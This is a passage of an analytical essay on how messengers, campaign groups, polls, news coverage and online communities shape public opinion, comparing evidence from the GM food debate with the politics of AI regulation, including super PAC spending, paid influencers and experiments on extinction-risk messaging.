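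The later paper *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* uses the hypothesis to explain differences among European countries, and cites studies in which people who trust environmental associations are less willing to accept GM food. But the original evidence is weaker than it may look. The European Union had only 15 members in 1999, and a list of ten institutions makes 45 possible pairs, so a few of the gaps in trust between institutions could match national opinion by chance. The direction of cause is also disputable, since people who already dislike GM food may trust campaigners for that reason, as Frewer's consumers seemed to.

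### Absolute opponents and confident ones

If some people oppose GM food whatever its effects, no messenger could win them over by talking about safety. Scott et al. surveyed US adults in 2013 and classified 803 of them by whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they thought it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 64% who were opposed, 71% also thought it should be prohibited regardless of benefits and risks, and Scott et al. call this group absolutists.

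Respondents also imagined scenes such as a woman eating tomatoes with inserted genes that keep them fresh. On a nine-point scale, absolutists rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, other opponents at 4.4 and supporters at 2.6. When the researchers held beliefs about risks and benefits constant, disgust still predicted support for legal restrictions, but trust in institutions such as agricultural companies did not. Trust may still matter indirectly, by changing how risky people think the food is. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions about four times as strongly as disgust did.

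*No Absolutism Here* (2016), a critique by Gray and Schein, also focuses on perceived risk. In their reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. They conclude that people who claim not to care about consequences care about them a great deal, and that their absolutism exists only in answers to hypothetical questions. The original researchers, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, rejected this in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* (2016).

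Other evidence gives some support to Gray and Schein. When the same respondents judged fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% of those with consistent answers were absolutists, which suggests that many people agree with absolutist statements to show how strongly they feel. And many American packaged foods contain GM corn or soy, so opponents probably eat them regularly, though often without knowing.

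A pilot study tested whether ten arguments for GM food could persuade absolutists. Of the participants asked before reading the arguments, 35% were absolutely opposed, compared with 29% of a separate group asked afterwards. Scott et al. concluded that the arguments had no reliable effect. But each group had fewer than 200 people, so the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about four, and the study could easily have missed a useful amount of persuasion.

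Opposition is even more absolute in Europe, where Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones said that consequences did not matter. But in a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the same team reported that opposition does respond to messages that answer people's moral objections. Reassurance about safety may have failed partly because it did not address those objections.

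Some strong opponents may not feel they need an intermediary. Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, attacks a paper by Philip Fernbach and colleagues whose title states that extreme opponents of GM food "know the least but think they know the most". The researchers asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, and tested them on 15 statements about science, such as that electrons are smaller than atoms. From no opposition to extreme opposition, scores fell by about eight points on a scale from −45 to 45, while people's ratings of their own understanding rose by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. So extreme opponents knew somewhat less than others but thought they knew considerably more. The same test on climate change found no clear pattern.

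Robinson, writing for GMWatch, objects that the paper makes opponents look like ignorant extremists. She has an obvious interest, but the quiz does have a weakness. It covered general science, so someone who worries about seed companies' power or unstudied effects could fail it without being wrong about either. This probably does not explain the whole result, because in a follow-up study 73% of those with concerns gave health or safety as their main reason. The correlation also does not show whether overconfidence makes people oppose GM food or opponents feel well informed because they read a lot of one-sided material.

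### Statements of agreement, corrections and labels

The most direct remedy is to tell people that scientists agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments that tested this on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 71st percentile of those who had not seen it. Belief in the scientific claim rose by only 0.12 standard deviations, or to about the 55th percentile. The results for GM food and climate change were very similar. People evidently learn what scientists think much more readily than they come to believe it, which is hard to explain if they defer to whoever knows most.

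The small effect still seems to be real. In Kerr and Wilson's (2018) *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, psychology students who read that scientists agree GM food is safe perceived more scientific agreement, and students who perceived more agreement tended to agree more themselves. *When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2024) tested such messages on 5,087 people in Spain. The messages made people more likely to think GM food safe and less likely to support a ban, even among those inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Reporting a higher degree of agreement did not consistently help, so people do not seem to weigh each additional expert as Goldman's novice might.

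Some people may not know what a scientific consensus is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change* describes research in which explaining the term before stating what most scientists think corrected false beliefs about GM food, but worked less well for climate change. Expert organizations can also correct false claims on social media by replying beneath the posts. Readers who have just seen a claim may pay more attention to the correction, but they could still believe the claim while accepting that experts disagree with it.

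Labels work differently, because they tell shoppers which foods are modified and let them choose. Opponents of compulsory labels feared that shoppers would see them as warnings. Vermont was the only state to put them into practice, starting in July 2016. A federal law replaced its rules within weeks, but the labels stayed on packages for months. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared Vermonters with other Americans before and after the labels appeared, and report in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that the labels reduced opposition to such food by 19%.

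The simplest version of their calculation is more modest. On a five-point scale, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while concern elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The difference between the two changes is

$$(3.62 - 3.85) - (3.27 - 3.23) \approx -0.28$$

That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly twice the effect of a consensus message on belief. The 19% comes from a model that gave Vermont its own trend over time and estimated the effect at −0.59. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so the model compared the later surveys with a projection in which opposition kept rising.

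The individual surveys are a reason for caution. Vermont's average was 3.74 in March 2014, 3.78 in 2015 and 4.01 in 2016, just before the labels. It fell to 3.47 in November 2016, just after them, but was back at 3.72 by March 2017. Elsewhere the March 2014 and March 2017 averages were identical. Much of the apparent effect therefore depends on one unusually high figure and the unusually low one that followed. Interviewers also asked Vermonters by telephone whether they opposed GM food, while other Americans answered online about whether it worried them as a health hazard. This difference matters less if its effect stayed constant. The safest conclusion is that the labels did not frighten people. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that the labels may have given shoppers a sense of control, but they did not test this.

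### When scientists give the warnings

Most scientists and the companies selling the seeds reassured the public about GM food, while campaigners warned against it. On AI, scientists and companies are on both sides. Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's Amodei warn of its risks, while LeCun and Nvidia's Huang reassure the public.

This change weakens announcements of scientific agreement more than any other remedy, because researchers don't agree about existential risk, and both camps can cite the 2023 survey of researchers. Even for GM food, where scientists did agree, telling people so changed their beliefs only about a fifth as much as it changed their perception of what scientists think.

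The trust gap does not depend on which side gives the warning, so it should still apply when both sides have scientists, though it is then harder to measure. The British figures suggest that trust may depend on who employs the scientists. Government scientists scored 30 points lower than university scientists on GM food, although people may have thought them equally well qualified. If the public treats company researchers in the same way, a professor who warns about AI should have an advantage over a company scientist who offers reassurance. Warnings from company heads do not fit this pattern, because people would expect company heads to reassure them.

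A government that consults the public on AI through open meetings and online forms should expect the problem GM Nation? had, whichever side turns out in greater numbers. It would also need a representative survey, preferably one that starts before the debate.

The overconfidence finding is less safe to apply to AI. The experts who might write the quiz disagree about how dangerous AI is, so we can't assume that people with strong fears about it know the least. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, the respondents who knew least about what AI can do were more lenient toward AI companies.

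GM food was also unusually easy to refuse. In the 2003 survey, 34% of Britons saw no benefit in it for themselves, and a shopper who avoided it could buy an ordinary tomato for about the same price. Many people already find chatbots useful, so warnings about AI may have to be more convincing than warnings about GM food to put people off using it. The same may not be true of winning support for regulation, since a voter can favor strict safety tests and still use a chatbot every day.

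## Whether campaign groups change views on AI regulation

Most groups that campaign on AI are new, and many Americans first come across them in an online ad or a sponsored video. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, was a familiar name in Britain long before GM food reached the shops. A voter who knows what a group wants can use its endorsement to judge a policy without studying it, and if she dislikes the group she can vote the other way. But if she is wrong about what the group wants, its endorsement will mislead her.

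### Knowing who is behind a proposal

The main evidence that endorsements help voters comes from a study of California's five 1988 insurance measures. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) compared each group of voters with those who knew a lot about the measures and also knew the insurance industry's position. People who knew little except the industry's position voted much like these well-informed voters.

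Lupia's test of knowledge gave respondents points for some boxes they left blank, so almost half of people guessing at random would have counted as knowledgeable. Twenty-five years later, the blogger jbroad rescored the same data, giving points only for right answers that people chose and subtracting points for wrong ones. The table shows how far each group's vote was from the benchmark, in percentage points, averaged over the five measures.

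| Voters | Lupia's scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Knew a lot about the measures but not the industry's position | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Knew little about the measures and not the industry's position | 27.5 | 26.3 |

The correction makes the result less dramatic, but knowing who backed a measure still brought people closer to the benchmark than knowing what was in it. This was an exit poll, though, not a randomized experiment. People who knew the industry's position may also have followed the campaign more closely or already disliked insurers.

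In California's 1988 vote on insurance reform, the insurance industry spent more than $65 million, partly through organizations that looked like consumer groups, while consumer activists spent about $2 million. Voters passed only Proposition 103, the measure the activists favored.

Insurers are an easy case because almost everyone can guess what they want. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, tested whether people can do the same with campaign groups in general. They asked 3,178 Americans to rate the ideology of two groups chosen at random from the 45 with the highest campaign receipts. About 40% of the answers were "don't know". Respondents were only about 10 points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Liberals, moderates and conservatives each tended to think the groups shared their own ideology, although all were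 judging the same set.

Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection, meaning that people assume an unfamiliar group agrees with them. They then showed respondents a real group's rating of their own member of Congress. The ratings did not make people better at working out how the member had voted. But respondents who saw a high rating were more likely to support the member's re-election, even when they disagreed with the group on policy. For example, a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich could become more supportive of her representative after seeing a high rating from an anti-tax group.

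These were surveys, and Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes may be short-lived or may not persist in a real campaign, where opponents have strong reason to explain who the group is. Still, the two studies suggest that an endorsement helps only when people can tell what the endorser wants. Many people have a fair idea of what an AI company wants, but it is much harder to tell what a committee with a patriotic name wants.

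### Who campaigns on AI, and with whose money

According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The center campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Most of the election spending on AI came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates.

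Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, traces $125 million of the group's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The group's rival, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

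*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network's election work. Anthropic's restriction may make less difference than it seems to, because when one large donor pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its remaining money on elections. Public First Action does not have to name its donors.

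Voters rarely see the names of these networks, let alone their funders. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which addresses Democrats, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, likewise ran ads for a Democrat and a Republican in Texas. None of these ads mentioned AI, so viewers got a party cue without learning what the sponsor wants on AI. Such ads may help elect sympathetic lawmakers, but they can hardly change anyone's view of regulation.

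Someone who did look up the funders could still be confused. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, points out that Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement while Leading the Future, which he funds, was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions. Under the agreement, companies promise to work with independent auditors. Brockman might sincerely prefer voluntary commitments to laws, but a voter who judges by motives might conclude that the agreement was for show.

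Safety organizations have less money for elections and mostly reach people through videos and open letters. They include ControlAI in Britain and the Future of Life Institute, whose survey of American opinion was cited earlier. Civil rights groups get less attention than either side. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told the Washington Post that the money going to the two camps had polarized the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from AI's effects on civil rights. Child-safety groups have the advantage of being familiar. Many American parents know Common Sense Media from its age ratings of films and apps, so they may already trust it when it takes a position on chatbots.

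### Paid creators on both sides

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, has paid lifestyle influencers to talk about AI. Taylor Lorenz described the campaign in WIRED, and The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, reprinted long excerpts in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Marketing agencies offered fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In one suggested script, the speaker worried that China might get her children's data. Two influencers who make videos about family life labeled their posts as ads but did not say who had paid for them.

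A more hidden campaign may have run on X for over a year. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identifies more than 80 influencers who were likely paid to share AI-related articles, mostly without disclosing the payment. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly specific. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address connected to Urban Legend, a firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. The articles often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and only three were cautious about AI. The investigation comes from The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the industry, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

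Safety groups pay creators too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's impact on society.

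Creators who take money from campaign groups do not always agree with them. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His audience may trust him partly because he says such things, which would make him a better messenger for ControlAI than someone it had coached.

Disclosure on the safety side also varies in how useful it is. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that the YouTube channel Siliconversations has received money from the Future of Life Institute, but few of the channel's viewers probably read that forum. Creators outside the AI dispute are often willing to hide payment. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), an undercover test shortly before the midterms, 35% of the TikTok influencers it contacted agreed to promote candidates without disclosing that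 they were paid.

### Whether naming the funder changes what people believe

Broockman and colleagues cite several studies in which naming an unfamiliar sponsor sometimes made a campaign ad more effective, and suggest that projection may explain it. If people discount speakers who stand to gain, we would expect naming the sponsor to weaken the ad instead.

If 100 people who want strict rules for AI saw a video arguing against such rules, with a label naming Build American AI as the sponsor, perhaps 10 would know the group opposes strict rules and think less of the video. Another 25 might like the sound of the name, assume the group agrees with them, and think better of the video. The other 65 would ignore the label. Disclosure laws are meant to help viewers recognize a sponsor's interests, but in this example the label would mislead more people than it informed and raise opinion of the video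 overall.

A label naming the people behind the group might work differently, because more viewers know what OpenAI's president has to gain. Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny similarly suggest in *Educating the Least Informed* that voters who know little about politics may be able to use an endorsement better if somebody explains who the group is.

Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosing who is behind a campaign video changes its effect on views about AI regulation. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same video with no label, the word "ad", the sponsor's name, or the name of the company or executive who funds the sponsor. They would need videos from both sides of the debate, since Anthropic's money might weaken a warning about AI as much as a link to OpenAI weakens a reassuring message.

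### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute took a different approach to the problem of unfamiliar groups by publishing a statement with well-known signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

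Readers of this list do not need to know the institute, because they will probably recognize somebody on it. They can go by Hinton if they look for competence, or by Beck or Rice if they look for shared values. The range of names also makes it harder to dismiss the statement as partisan, which is how Levy thinks conservatives came to discount climate scientists.

Goldman's argument about counting experts applies here. Bannon and Rice are unlikely to have copied each other's politics, but both could have got their views on superintelligence from the same few researchers, and everyone signed a text the organizers wrote. So the list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. The list could also put off liberals who notice Bannon first and conservatives who notice Rice first.

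No published study appears to have measured the statement's effect on opinion. The institute's own survey ended on October 5, more than two weeks before the statement came out. Repeating the survey with a new sample in November would have shown whether opinion had moved, but not why. An experiment could do better by giving different groups the same text with no names, with only scientists' names, with names from their own party, or with names from both parties.

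The institute has kept to this approach. In 2026 Beck, Bannon, Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, along with labor unions and a conservative think tank. It had broader themes, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. It is easier to build a wide coalition around a mild demand, and people who hear about the declaration may learn little about which risks its supporters consider serious.

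### Polls that campaign groups pay for

Groups also use polls to show lawmakers and journalists that the public is on their side. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* collects dozens of polls. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, so it had reason to pick results that supported its position.

One poll in the collection shows how much wording can matter. In May 2025, Echelon Insights polled likely voters for Common Sense Media about a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI. Nearly three in five opposed it, while 81% agreed that Congress should not ban states from enforcing their own laws "when it comes to protecting kids' safety and privacy online". Both questions concern whether Congress should stop states from making rules, but support for the states was over 20 points higher in the second.

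The mention of children probably explains much of the gap. The second question also covers online safety in general, not just AI, and people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't offered the opposite one. A campaigner who quoted the 81% as opposition to the AI moratorium would be exaggerating that opposition. To isolate the effect of mentioning children, the pollster would have had to ask all respondents about the same moratorium and mention children to only a random half.

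Both sides can find support in other polls. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both. People can consistently want a technology to slow down and still feel obliged to learn it. But a safety group could quote just the first figure, and a company selling AI training could quote just the second.

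Making a proposal milder does not necessarily win it more support. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, reported in January 2025 that 73% of Americans would require companies to follow safety standards and get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that the institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found 68% support for a "formal review process" before release. The milder proposal had slightly less support, though the gap could be due to chance. Support was equal across the parties in the first poll but 12 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in the second. The polls were 17 months apart, and President Trump had asked companies to submit models voluntarily shortly before the second, so either politics or wording could explain the change.

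Sponsored polls are still a fair guide to which side has the majority. Gallup's 2025 poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping America ahead in technology, found that 80% favored keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows. That result did not obviously suit the sponsor, and it is close to the 86% support for independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Sponsored polls are much less reliable on the size of the majority, which campaigners tend to put in the headline.

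### Opinion, salience and lawmakers

The majorities who want regulation are so large that campaign groups could hardly have created that demand in a year or two of advertising. The groups might have raised the issue's salience, meaning how high people rank it among the problems they care about, or they might mostly have affected lawmakers.

The most expensive test so far was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulated. In an interview with The Intercept, Bores credited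 the spending with drawing attention to AI. If he is right, Leading the Future's spending drew attention to an issue on which most people disagree with it.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost, and on the same day voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats to win. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

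Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Many of them would probably have lost anyway. Wins are equally hard to interpret. The crypto industry's super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

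The money could influence policy without changing voters' minds. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and a member who saw $8 million go into one primary may be careful about AI bills. Safety groups also approach lawmakers directly. *Videos covering AI news and politics*, a grant application, credits ControlAI with persuading more than 100 British lawmakers to join its campaign. The applicant was an admirer seeking funds, and lawmakers risk little by joining a campaign, so the number who later voted differently would be better evidence of influence.

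The groups' own message tests can't show whether campaigns change views either. In a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents rated warnings about jobs and children as more motivating than warnings about extinction, but people who call a message motivating may not act on it.

Campaign groups could learn much more about their influence if they chose their targets at random. A safety group could run its sponsored videos in a random half of 100 similar districts, and an independent pollster could survey the same people in all 100 before the campaign and a month after it. Comparing the two sets of districts would show whether the videos changed support for safety testing (persuasion) and whether they changed where people rank AI among national problems (salience). The group could also brief a random half of 200 state legislators, and researchers could compare how the two halves voted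 on the next AI bill. The group would have to commit in advance to publishing the results, because groups that raise money by claiming influence have little reason to report finding none.

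## How news, online communities and chatbots pass on claims about AI

Few voters hear Hinton or Amodei speak at length. Most get a sentence or two that a reporter, a creator or a piece of software has selected. Voters can't trust or distrust a speaker they never hear from, so the selection matters as well as the speaker's reputation.

### The two-step flow

During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio. The voters mentioned political conversations more often than anything they had read or heard on the radio. In *His Master's Voice*, Lazarsfeld's former student Elihu Katz (2022) recalls that the researchers came to suspect that the people who influenced others in these conversations followed political news more closely than those they influenced. Lazarsfeld hypothesized a "two-step flow", in which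 ideas pass from the media to these "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else.

Opinion leaders were mostly ordinary people, and few of them led on everything. Among the women of Decatur, Illinois, whom Katz and Lazarsfeld studied in *Personal Influence*, fashion leaders were no more likely than other women to be leaders on public affairs. The two-step flow hypothesis was hard to test because a survey of strangers leaves out the friends and colleagues who influenced them. Researchers tried several ways around this, and Katz's review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), concludes that their results largely supported the hypothesis while refining it.

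Online creators play the same role on a larger scale. An opinion leader in Decatur knew the people she advised, usually had nothing to sell them, and would have to face them if she turned out to be wrong. A creator with a million followers knows almost none of them and earns money from their attention, and sometimes from a campaign group as well. Followers may still feel they know the creator, which makes it easy to assume that the creator shares their values.

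When a popular creator misunderstands a paper on AI, all the followers get the same mistake, and a friend who hears it from several of them may take it for independent confirmation. In 1940, an opinion leader who misunderstood a newspaper article misled perhaps a dozen people, and their neighbors might have heard a better version from someone else.

### Whom journalists quote

Creators get much of what they say about AI from the news, and journalists rely on the people who will talk to them. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Industry sources, mostly chief executives and other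 senior managers, were almost twice as common as academic ones and six times as common as government ones. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined AI articles that the *New York Times* published between January and March 2024. Sixty-seven percent of the people the newspaper quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society groups. The newspaper tended to call people inside the industry "AI experts", while one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

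Some of this imbalance is hard to avoid, since companies are often the subject of the story. One article in Barakat's sample covered a lawsuit by the social network X against a group that studies hate speech, so it had to mention X. Journalists can also quote an executive without endorsing him.

German newspapers were more balanced, at least by job title. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, studied articles about tools like ChatGPT in ten newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, and found scientists and entrepreneurs nearly equally represented. But most of the speakers had practical experience of developing AI, often with links to AI companies. Fewer had scientific knowledge of how the technology works or assessed its effects professionally. Counting scientists can therefore exaggerate how much independent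 judgment readers get, which matters if readers trust professors because they assume professors have no commercial interest.

Industry sources do not always produce flattering coverage. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI took off. The tone was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* also describes more critical reporting than researchers had assumed, in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. By contrast, Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2018 British study, cites a review of 30 studies by other researchers in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The review found largely positive evaluations of AI and a focus on its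 economic side. These findings may differ because elite papers are more critical than the rest, or because coverage became more critical over time.

Outlets that spread false information seem to account for very little of the coverage of generative AI. Between January 2022 and July 2025, the European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 articles on the subject from mainstream European media and 4,813, under 2% of the total, from sources that fact-checkers had identified as frequent spreaders of falsehoods. These figures don't measure readership, and one false story can reach more people than many accurate ones combined.

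These studies cover AI products and business as well as policy, and none measured what readers believed afterward. If readers discount companies' claims, as the motives view predicts, quoting executives may do the companies little good, but it can still leave readers without the sources they say they trust most.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's experiments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risk, measured what people believed after seeing the media it showed them. In December 2022 it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. Each group of 50 saw one of ten articles or videos, including a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, pieces from Vox and the *Washington Post*, three Dutch newspaper articles and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

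Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

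The CNN clip did especially well, and readers of the summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's scientific reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that more than three quarters of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a much less famous author who speaks very well.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round with 350 Americans in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern about the risk from 0 to 10. The table gives the observatory's results.

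| Item | At least some trust in the outlet | Rise in concern | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from going rogue | Over 80% | 1.5 | About 8 points |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | Over 80% | 1.5 | 9 points |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | Over 80% | 1.3 | 9 points |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 1.3 | 11 points |
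| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | 1.3 | About 4 points |
| Fox News, article on Hinton | 55% | 0.9 | About 4 points |
| Fox News, video of a White House response | 62% | 0.7 | About 8 points |

The observatory concludes that reputable outlets have more influence. The concern column fits this, but the other results are less tidy. The Fox video raised the average estimate as much as *The Economist* did, and one of the *Time* articles did no better than the Fox article. (Barten, a co-author of that *Time* article, founded the observatory, which evidently did not hide a disappointing result.)

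The items also differed in ways other than how much people trusted the outlet. Yudkowsky's article argued for shutting AI development down, while the Fox video showed the White House answering a question about it, so we would expect them to have different effects even if they came from the same outlet. Hovland and Weiss avoided this problem at Yale by attributing the same article to different sources. Politics may also have mattered. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A sample like that would probably trust Fox less than Americans overall do.

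Neither round included a group that saw nothing about AI, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for, as in Bisconti's tests of messages about nuclear power. The measure also counted any rise in a participant's estimate, however small, as greater awareness, and counted falls as no effect. If half of a group changed their estimates at random, about a quarter of the whole group would appear to have become more aware. The true effects are therefore probably smaller than the reported ones, and nobody checked how long they lasted.

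In the first round, participants rated mainstream outlets as more trustworthy than YouTube channels. The observatory did not study why. Participants may have thought that newspapers check their facts (competence) or that YouTubers exaggerate to get views (motives). The choice of channels may also explain the rating. One of the two videos from outside the mainstream media was "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E" by PewDiePie, who became famous for playing video games, and the other promoted Elon Musk's "LAST WARNING". A science channel such as SciShow might well have scored higher.

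Participants who had become more aware of the risk widely favored a government role in regulating AI, but people who already favored regulation may have been the easiest to alarm. So although these experiments are the closest of their kind to AI policy, they are better evidence about fear of AI than about support for particular rules.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

People who get their news about AI from an online community may differ from Prolific's volunteers, because the community affects both what they hear and whom they believe. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a community an epistemic bubble if other voices are missing, often by accident, and an echo chamber if members hear those voices but have already learned to distrust them.

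Someone whose feed is full of new AI products is in a bubble if she has never come across the argument for safety testing. Another person might hear about Hinton every week from a podcaster who says everyone warning about AI is after funding or control. He is in an echo chamber, and he may know the arguments for testing quite well.

The two need different remedies. Showing someone in a bubble the missing evidence may be enough. In an echo chamber, the same evidence can strengthen the leader's hold, because the leader has predicted it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the podcaster is a reliable guide to the AI debate. He says that scientists will soon issue a frightening open letter. She thinks such a letter is 95% likely if he is reliable and 50% likely if he isn't. When the letter appears, her confidence in him should rise to

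$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.74$$

Her arithmetic is right, but her 50% is probably too low. Scientists who think AI is dangerous would write such letters whether or not the podcaster understands their motives. If she put the chance at 95% either way, she would learn nothing about the podcaster from the letter.

Nguyen thinks that people leave echo chambers by coming to trust someone outside. He gives the example of a prominent young white nationalist who left the movement after a Jewish fellow student repeatedly invited him to dinner. This is much closer to the personal influence that Lazarsfeld and Katz studied than to persuasion by a better-argued article.

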